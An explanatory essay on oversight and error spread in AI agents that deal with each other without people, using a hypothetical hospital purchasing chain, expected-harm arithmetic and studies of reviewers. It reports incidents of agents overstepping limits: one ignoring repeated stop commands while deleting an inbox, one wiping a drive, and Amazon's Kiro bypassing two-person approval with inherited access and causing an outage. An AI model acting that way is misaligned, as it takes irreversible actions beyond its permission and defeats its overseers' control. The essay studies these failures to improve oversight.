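# Risk limits and accountability for AI agents that interact without people

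## Agents that deal only with other agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps. It plans, acts through software tools such as a web browser or a payment system, observes the result, and plans again. Usually a person has some part in this cycle, even if only to read the results. In an agent-only system, two or more agents affect each other while they run, and nobody approves, reads or takes part in what passes between them. An error in such a system can spread through several companies' software before anyone sees it, which is one reason many governments and researchers advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks.

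In this hypothetical example, a hospital buys its supplies through AI agents similar to ones that already exist. The hospital's ordering agent monitors the stockroom records and orders whatever runs low. A distributor's sales agent quotes a price and a delivery date, accepts the order, and then reserves space on a truck through a freight company's booking agent. The same three agents handle paper towels on Monday and a medicine that has to stay cold on Tuesday. The hospital has a supply contract with the distributor, and the distributor pays the freight company, but the hospital and the freight company have no contract with each other.

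The hospital is the *principal* of its ordering agent, the person or organisation that an agent acts for. It is also the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to use. The *developer*, which built the agent, may be a software firm that the hospital has little contact with. The principal and deployer can also differ. If the hospital hired a purchasing service to run the agent, the service would be the deployer and the hospital would still be the principal.

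### The loop, and what joins agents into a system

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that it continues among the leading AI companies. OpenAI's definition stresses completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses a language model that directs its own process and tool use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, offers a workable test in which a system counts as an agent only if it plans, acts and observes in a loop.

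The loop needs more than a model. The language model does the planning. Software around it, the *harness*, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in, and can also pause for someone's approval. Further software supplies tools and memory. Suppose the stockroom is down to two days of gloves. The ordering agent's model produces a request for a quotation, the harness sends it, and the answer comes back that the usual brand is out of stock until Friday. The model now works out a new plan and the agent asks about another brand. A fixed script that reorders gloves at a set level would have got stuck there. (Words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe the software's behaviour. As Reid and colleagues stress, they imply nothing about humanlike understanding or intent.)

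Two agents belong to one system if the behaviour of one can depend on the other. The link may be a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both agents read and write. For example, two office assistants that never message each other are linked if they both edit the same calendar. Two running copies of one agent, each with its own task and history, also count as two agents. These links matter because the whole system can then behave in ways that nobody could predict from the design of any one part.

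IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes three common arrangements:

- **Sequence.** Each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The hospital's purchase runs this way, from ordering to sale to transport.
- **Supervisor.** One agent coordinates specialised agents and calls on them as if they were tools.
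- **Swarm.** Agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as the need arises.

A sequence suits a task with settled steps, while a swarm may work better for an open-ended inquiry. Splitting the work also lets a deployer give each agent only the tools and permissions its part requires. Real systems mix the patterns. For example, the distributor's sales agent might be a supervisor that consults one agent about stock and another about prices, and the hospital would have no way of knowing.

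### Autonomy and action space

People who call an agent "powerful" may mean that it has a large action space or that it has high autonomy. *Action space* is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. *Autonomy* is how freely it decides what to do without stopping to consult anyone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction and illustrates it with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. That agent has high autonomy if it runs unattended all day, though it can do very little. An agent with many tools has low autonomy if it keeps asking its user for guidance.

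The hospital can therefore limit its ordering agent in two ways. It can let the agent buy without asking, but only paper towels and only up to a few hundred dollars. Or it can let the agent prepare orders for every medicine on the hospital's list and have a pharmacist approve each one. Feng and colleagues also conclude that autonomy is a design decision, so a better model does not by itself make an agent more autonomous. Developers can hold a very capable model to a low level of autonomy, or let a weak one run alone on a simple enough task.

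Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators and industry can build on. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. IMDA cites their essay but uses four levels. The two scales line up roughly as follows.

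| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the user does | Nearest IMDA level | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Agent proposes, human operates | A buyer writes the order and the agent looks up prices |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | Agent and human collaborate | Buyer and agent divide the shopping list |
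| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and advice while the agent leads | No separate level | The agent drafts the order and asks which brand the wards prefer |
| 4. Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Agent operates, human approves | The buyer approves only orders above a set sum |
| 5. Observer | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | Agent operates, human observes | The agent buys everything and the buyer may look at the record |

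The scale in the first column can mislead here because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". When the sales agent asks for a truck, it becomes the booking agent's user and could approve every step the booking agent takes. The booking agent would then rank low on the scale even though no person was involved. IMDA's levels avoid this problem because each one names a human. Anyone who reads that an agent "requires approval" still needs to find out who or what gives that approval.

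### What "no human" means

In an agent-only system, a developer still builds each agent, the hospital's purchasing office writes its instructions and spending limits, and someone starts it. But no person is involved at *run time*, while the agents deal with each other.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly about their reading tastes with Claude, Anthropic's model. An agent for each employee then negotiated trades with the other agents. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. That seems to me the natural weak point of the arrangement,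 since nobody is there to add later what a person forgot to mention at the start.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review among the forms of oversight. A system is not agent-only if it has a *human in the loop*, who must approve an action before it takes effect, or a *human on the loop*, who watches and can step in but whose approval the action does not wait for. A system with only batch review is still agent-only, because the reviewer sees actions after they are finished. An off-switch does not change this if nobody is there to use it.

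The label can also fit one transaction and not the next. If a hospital's pharmacist approves orders for medicines but orders for paper towels go through without review, only the towel orders are agent-only. Even developers have not settled where to require approval. In October 2026 Anthropic was still weighing how often a negotiating agent should check back with its user, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of reporting by the Financial Times. The Singapore document states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions. This creates pressure to use fewer checkpoints.

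### Three governance settings

How much anyone can do about a misbehaving system depends on who controls its agents. Reid and colleagues sort systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. It can test them together, read all the logs and switch everything off. Renting the model from an AI vendor does not change this, because the vendor and the organisation are then jointly running one agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents under rules they have all accepted, such as a marketplace's terms or an agreement among partners. Each can stop only its own agents. In an *open environment*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority over them, and an agent may not be able to tell whom its counterpart works for, or whether the counterpart is an agent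 at all.

A company can leave the first setting without noticing. Suppose the distributor built its sales agent to answer emails from human buyers. The distributor owns every agent involved, so its managers classify the system as singular governance. Then the hospital switches on its ordering agent, which writes from the same address the buyers used. Nothing has changed at the distributor, yet its system now includes an agent that it never tested and cannot stop. Reid and colleagues warn of this misclassification when a customer or supplier starts to use an agent. Elsewhere they write that an organisation enters the wider settings by choosing to operate there. That is only loosely true of the distributor, which chose to take orders by email, perhaps years earlier.

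The distributor's arrangement with the hospital is federated if the hospital has accepted terms that cover the conduct of agents. If their supply contract covers prices and returns but not agents, the arrangement is closer to the open case, even though the two companies know each other well.

### Agents in use in 2026

Agent-only systems like the hospital's were still uncommon in 2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in the middle of that year companies had many agents but rarely linked them on purpose. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. The main exception was coding, where commercial agents start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Customer-facing agents tended to have narrow jobs and strict limits. Some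 worked in stages, with one agent routing a query to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time and it received the full original request, which left little room for misunderstanding.

Purchasing and freight were closer to the example than most fields. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set bounds, and HappyRobot's agents haggle over rates and book loads for freight operators including DHL and Flexport. Reid and colleagues report that in both cases the other side was human or largely so. On 4 December 2026, *When Agents Meet*, by Venkit, Wu and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, still described a personal assistant talking to three car dealers' sales agents as a "near future" scenario.

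Later evidence mostly agrees with the Gradient Institute's snapshot. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. Use of agents was spreading, but none of the organisations reported giving them unrestricted autonomy, and they used them mainly for work where errors were bounded or reversible. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that companies such as Adobe and Kyndryl are moving towards fewer, more targeted deployments.

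However, the data company Databricks found that multi-agent workflows among its more than 20,000 customers rose by 327% in four months, according to *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration* (Trent, 2026). This growth rate is hard to interpret without a starting level, and a supervisor with two helpers inside one firm could count as much as a link between companies. Deliberate links across business functions could therefore still be rare, but the growth suggests that a mid-2026 snapshot will soon be out of date.

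It is harder to establish how many of these systems run without a person. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 16 of 20 case studies followed workflows that people had laid out in advance, but those figures are a year old. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a more recent survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents either allowed some changes to live software on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. These figures combine current practice with plans, and such a steep fall in one month may be partly due to who answered.

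Consumers can adopt agents more easily than companies can because they do not need approval from a compliance department. Anyone can install OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026 that can check its owner in for a flight or work through a company's customer-service system. Reid and colleagues report that such agents had begun to appear as "users" of services that companies built for people. A company that has never linked two agents of its own can therefore end up with an agent-only system when a customer uses an agent to contact the company's agent.

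## What a person in the loop prevents, and when review fails

Suppose the hospital's ordering agent requests 400 vials of a medicine when the ward needs 40. A pharmacist who reviews the order may notice the extra zero and stop the order before the distributor ships it. The pharmacist may also know something that isn't in the stockroom records, such as that the ward closes for repairs next week, and change an order that looks correct. If the delivery causes trouble, the hospital has someone who can explain why the order went through and answer for it.

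A person can notice an agent's error early and still be unable to prevent the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an OpenClaw agent start to mass-delete her inbox. She told it to stop several times from her phone, with no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

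The context a person supplies may matter as much as the mistakes they catch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give missing technical context or a correction. A person can also answer for a decision, but only if they actually made a judgement. A hospital that puts a pharmacist's name on orders the pharmacist had no time to read has someone to blame, even though nobody made a decision about those orders.

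### A model of expected harm

A simple formula shows how much depends on the reviewer:

**expected harm = n × p × (1 − d) × s**

Here *n* is the number of actions, *p* is the share of them that contain an error, *d* is the share of errors that someone catches in time, and *s* is the average loss from an uncaught error. Noticing and stopping errors both raise *d*. Supplying context mostly lowers *p*. Answering for the decision does not appear in the formula.

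Suppose the agent places 10,000 orders and gets 0.5% of them, or 50, wrong. A mistake in an order for paper towels might cost 20 euros to fix, while one in an order for refrigerated medicine might cost the hospital 50,000 euros, including the spoiled stock and the delayed treatment.

| Share of errors caught in time (*d*) | Uncaught errors | Harm at 20 euros each | Harm at 50,000 euros each |
|---|---|---|---|
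| 0.8 | 10 | 200 euros | 500,000 euros |
| 0.2 | 40 | 800 euros | 2,000,000 euros |
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 euros | 2,500,000 euros |

With paper towels, even the good reviewer saves only 800 euros over 10,000 orders, or eight cents an order. If each review takes one minute and the reviewer earns 30 euros an hour, a review costs 50 cents, so the hospital loses money by checking. With the medicine, the same one-minute review saves 200 euros.

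The last column also shows that a good reviewer can do little alone when errors are expensive. The pharmacist would have to catch 99.96% of the errors in medicine orders to bring the harm down to the 1,000 euros that unreviewed towel orders cost. The hospital would do better to combine review with other measures, such as a delay during which it can cancel an order.

The formula treats errors as separate events, but one agent can pass its error to others. It uses an average cost, though a single terrible order could account for most of the harm. It also treats *d* as fixed, but *d* may fall as the agent improves, because people who rarely see an error stop looking for one. If the error rate halves to 0.25% while *d* drops from 0.8 to 0.4, uncaught errors rise from 10 to 15, so the agent does more damage despite making fewer errors.

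### Why reviewers catch less than they seem to

*d* is the product of the share of orders that someone reads, the share of errors in those orders that the reader notices, and the share of those errors that the reader can still stop. If pharmacists read 80% of orders, notice half the errors in them and can stop 90% of those, *d* is 0.36. A manager who knows that staff read most orders and can nearly always cancel one could easily believe *d* was twice that.

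The most obvious reason review fails is volume. If the agent produces 250 orders a day and the pharmacists can read 200, the queue grows by 50 a day. Orders then wait, which is dangerous in a hospital, or some go through unread, or the pharmacists read faster. One failure that Reid and colleagues worry about in systems of several agents is that oversight saturates before people can step in. A reviewer who wants to know why the agent chose a supplier also has to follow its plan, the tools it used and its messages to other agents, and much of this may have changed by the time anyone looks.

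Seeing a machine's answer also changes how people judge. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes this worse, since people are more likely to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect these older findings to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators with less practice at the task they must take over when it fails. A pharmacist who has approved orders for three years without writing one may no longer know what a normal order looks like.

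Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest, as a hypothesis, that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their actions. A tired reviewer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder to check.

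*Approval fatigue* is better documented. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. But a high approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading. In the hospital example, 99.5% of orders are correct, so a perfect pharmacist would approve 99.5% of them, and one who never looked would approve 100%. Measuring *d* requires knowing which orders were wrong.

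### How well people catch agents' errors

Two laboratory studies from 2026 measured this by giving people work that contained known errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, a *d* of about 0.39. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. When the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem, people readily identified the faulty code.

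Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, this is weak evidence, but it fits the worry that reviewers who lose their skill also lose their ability to review.

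Better displays may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for reviewing an agent's work on web tasks. It listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged finished answers, half of them wrong, with the old interface and with the new one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from marking fewer correct answers as wrong. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

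In an earlier session of the same project, a participant was ordering a pizza with an agent. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed the log, but the basket held only two. The hospital's pharmacist could make the same mistake by reading the agent's summary of an order without opening the order itself.

In these studies, *d* is roughly 0.4 to 0.55 when nothing flags the error. At 0.4, the expected harm from the hospital's medicine orders is 1.5 million euros, three times the figure at 0.8. These estimates may not apply to a pharmacy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and that research on real workplaces has barely begun. A pharmacist may know medicines better than the participants knew the code they were checking. But the participants met errors in at least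 half of their tasks, which should have kept them alert, whereas the pharmacist would meet an error in only one of every 200 orders.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest several ways to raise *d*. Reviewers can write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the task without the agent. Employers can move people between tasks and keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the reviewer's role. They can also plant known errors, called *canaries*, in the agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. That would give the hospital its own estimate of *d*, though Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

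They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. The difference is real, but it does not rule out adaptation. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their earlier work, but most reviewers never get such feedback.

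### How much agent activity people supervise

The best public figures come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which covers about a million *tool calls* (single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents built on its models. Agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

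Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the figures for supervision are upper limits. They also count calls where a person was involved "in some way", which is a looser standard than required approval. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output and undo most changes. Even a small share of irreversible actions adds up over a long task. If they were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one.

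Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. In Claude Code, new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the terms used here, people move from being in the loop to being on it, where they can still help provided they are actually watching.

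By August 2026 many users had turned off the permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program not to ask again before running commands. Anthropic then made "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions by risk) takes over much of the checking, the default on several of its plans. The company says that tests by its own staff and by outsiders suggest that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles the prompts. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible given how people behave after seeing many prompts. It implies that software can supply part of *d*, though software cannot supply context that somebody knows but hasn't written down.

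### Failures at low and high autonomy

Wang and colleagues instead studied failures that had already happened. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records, and checked 950 candidates against the original news reports. They kept 695 cases in which a deployed system had failed in its dealings with a person. Two researchers read a random 200 of these, grouped the failures into types and revised the groups more than sixteen times, ending with 12 *failure modes*. They also classed 453 of the incidents as low-autonomy, meaning a person took part in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high-autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead and the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed.

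| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause or redirect the agent | 45 | 36 |
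| | Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The error is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | Failed intervention | An attempt to stop the agent does not restore control | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
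| Over time | Behavioural drift | The agent strays from its role over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose carries over to another | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | Users rely on the system for support or judgement they once supplied themselves | 49 | 5 |

One incident can count under several modes. All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, so keeping a person closely involved did not rule out any of them. The levels differed in how far the harm reached and whether anyone could reverse it. At low autonomy the system typically produced a wrong statement, which a person could check before acting on it, while at high autonomy the agent had already acted. One agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system and could not restore the place. Another was clearing one project's temporary files and deleted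 the user's entire drive, with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Reach and reversibility are both part of *s* in the formula.

Required approval can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Amazon normally requires two people to approve a change to live software. Its coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed that rule. It then deleted and recreated a working environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

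The counts do not measure how common each failure is, because journalists and volunteers choose what to report. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of the counts. The most striking contrast, 54 to 6 for failures that left no time to intervene, partly follows from defining high autonomy as less frequent human involvement. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products. The study excludes failures that took place entirely among agents unless they reached people. It therefore offers little evidence about how the hospital's three agents might go wrong together, though it does suggest what the hospital would face afterwards.

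### The argument against full autonomy, and the replies

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. The paper grades systems by what the model decides. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successive levels above that, it chooses which path a program takes, which tools to use, and how to carry out many steps with tools its developers provided. At the highest level, a *fully autonomous* agent can write and run its own code beyond any limits set in advance.

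The argument against full autonomy starts from the unreliability of language models, which make errors that look correct and can act differently in similar situations. With more autonomy, an error becomes an action, and later steps build on it. Individually harmless steps may also combine into something harmful. Developers can withhold dangerous tools as long as they provide all the tools, but an agent that writes its own can get around a limit or do damage that nobody thought to guard against. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and found that greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks, but they saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

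Mitchell and colleagues (2025) report that supporters of full autonomy hope it would help explain human intelligence, make up for human error and solve problems such as hunger. They respond that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems, and recommend semi-autonomous agents instead.

This conclusion covers less than the title suggests. The hospital's ordering agent uses purchasing tools that its developer chose, so it is not fully autonomous in this sense even if no person ever reads an order. But the paper's summary of the levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding agents confined to a *sandbox*, an isolated area where they can do little damage. The definition based on limits makes more sense, because the limits keep *s* from growing without end.

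The main principle of *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) is that people who are entitled to use an online service should normally be free to use it through an authenticated agent. The agent only exercises a right its user already has. It should disclose its purpose and whom it works for, and platforms should restrict it only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means. Such agents could give ordinary people help that now goes mainly to the wealthy, such as negotiating terms or challenging an unfair charge. Pattison and colleagues concede that many agents together may collude or set off cascading failures. Their subject is whether websites may block agents, so they do not settle when a person should approve what an agent does.

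Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes, because these create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its view, what matters is that someone can monitor the agent and intervene. This is reasonable when a programmer is sitting in front of Claude Code, but nobody is in that position in an agent-only system.

The formula helps to show where each side is right. Without review, the expected harm per order is *p* × *s*, which comes to 10 cents for paper towels and 250 euros for the medicine. If the agent saves a buyer ten minutes, worth 5 euros, that saving far exceeds the expected harm for towels but falls far short of it for the medicine. Authentication does little to change this, because a genuine order can still be wrong. It lets the distributor confirm that the order comes from the hospital, which keeps out impostors and helps to establish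 who is accountable for the order.

Limiting the harm from each error can do much more. If a limit kept the harm from any error below 500 euros, 50 uncaught errors would cost at most 25,000 euros, a twentieth of what the medicine errors cost with a reviewer who catches 80% of them. A spending cap wouldn't be enough for the hospital, because it limits only the price of a purchase, and a 40-euro medicine that spoils in transit can still injure a patient.

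Mitchell's later paper with Ghosh and Passi highlights a weakness of semi-autonomy. Keeping a pharmacist in the loop lowers the expected harm only to the extent that *d* is above zero. If the pharmacist approves everything, the hospital pays another salary without reducing the harm. Before relying on review for medicines, the hospital could plant known errors among the orders and count how many the pharmacists catch. If they miss most of them, requiring a signature gives patients little protection, and the hospital would need to stop the agent from handling those orders or find another way to limit the damage.

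## How errors spread from agent to agent

Connected agents take each other's output as input, so one mistake can lead to several more, which the formula for expected harm leaves out. This can happen even when the agents share a goal. The hospital, the distributor and the freight company all want the right medicine to arrive cold and on time, and their agents can still fail together. (Opposed interests, such as over the price, add other ways to fail.)

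*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from the Gradient Institute, describes how interaction between agents makes some familiar single-agent failures more or less common and creates new failures that no single agent could have.

### A misread handoff

Suppose the ordering agent asks for 40 vials of a vaccine, refrigerated, by Tuesday. The sales agent accepts and asks the booking agent for a truck that will "keep the goods cold". The booking agent mostly handles frozen food, so it reserves a freezer truck, and freezing ruins the vaccine. Neither message was false, but the sales agent left out the temperature, and the booking agent guessed it instead of asking.

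*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of such failures that several later papers use. Expert annotators studied 150 records of agent runs and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then applied the types to more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks. The types fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and failures to check the result. Roughly a third of the failures were misunderstandings, in which agents withheld information, didn't ask for clarification, strayed from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning.

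Those runs used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so the proportions are out of date. The types are less dated. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports clear cases from two of the three groups in its own experiments.

The main remedy is a *structured handoff*, where agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. The distributor's form could require a product code, a quantity, a unit, and a minimum and maximum temperature. If a temperature is missing, the booking agent's software rejects the request and prompts the sender for it. Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective controls, and report that GitHub's engineers blame unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability". A form also leaves less room for details the receiver should not have, such as a patient's name.

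*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compared loose and structured handoffs between agents on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and school exam subjects. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and worked through the question, and a critic reviewed the outcome. With Claude Sonnet 4 in all three roles, the structured version raised accuracy on the programming questions from 61% to 98%. On the logic questions, the same three agents scored about 80% either way. The structured version also gave the agents clearer roles, so the structured handoffs may not account for all of the improvement. It cost two to three times as much as using one model alone and could take 20 to 25 seconds, compared with about two seconds for a light set-up.

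A form contains only the fields its designer thought of, and an agent can still put a wrong value in the right field. For example, it could enter minus 20 degrees, which is a valid temperature, when the correct temperature is different. The three companies also have to agree on one form, because the hospital can impose its own only on agents it controls.

### An early error that later agents accept

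A purchase might take ten steps, from reading the stockroom record to confirming the delivery time. If each step is right 98% of the time and one wrong step spoils the order, the chance that all ten are right is

**0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82**

Nearly one order in five fails, although each step looks reliable by itself. To get 99% of orders right, each step would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing repairs an error. If checks corrected half the errors at every step, each step would be 99% reliable and about 90% of orders would succeed. Success would also be higher if the errors clustered on the same difficult orders, reaching 98% if all ten steps failed on exactly the same ones.

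Later agents could in principle correct earlier errors, but they often have no sign that anything is wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, a chain of agents settled on a confident probability even though no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

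Barrak measured how well later agents correct earlier errors, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight line-ups. The planner's error rate was the best predictor of failure. Across all eight, planners gave 901 wrong answers in 5,384 attempts, and the published accuracies imply that nearly 700 final answers were wrong. The two agents after the planner therefore reduced the number of wrong answers by only about a quarter, including the new errors they introduced.

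The average covers planners with very different results. When GPT-4o planned, 403 wrong plans led to 235 wrong final answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro planned, there were only 190 wrong plans but about as many wrong final answers. A strong planner's remaining mistakes are probably on the hardest questions, where the later agents go wrong too. All three models are now old, and newer ones would make fewer errors on these questions. The result still suggests that as agents improve, their remaining errors will be harder for other agents to catch.

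How the agents are arranged also matters. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same tools and computing budget.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error factor |
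|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate in rounds until they agree | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A supervisor hands out work and checks it | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A supervisor, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

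The factors in the last column are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. A factor of 17.2 therefore does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The independent agents failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, the factor no longer predicted how well a system performed.

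Results also varied much more between tasks than the averages suggest. In financial analysis, where agents can study separate questions at the same time, agents with a supervisor did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move depends on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The hospital's purchase is more like the planning game, but the hospital cannot simply merge three companies' agents into one.

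A supervisor can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error like an infection. Let β be the rate at which an agent passes the error to a neighbour and δ the rate at which agents recover from it. At first the error grows if

**β × ρ > δ**

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their connections). If four agents all talk to each other, each has three neighbours and ρ is 3. With β at 0.2 and δ at 0.5, the error spreads, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If each agent talks to only two others, ρ is 2 and the error dies out.

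In the paper's experiments, errors spread quickly through densely connected systems and through those with a central hub. A hub that relays messages without checking them can give the same mistake to every agent at once. The supervisors in Kim and Gu's study limited the spread of errors, but they checked the work before using it.

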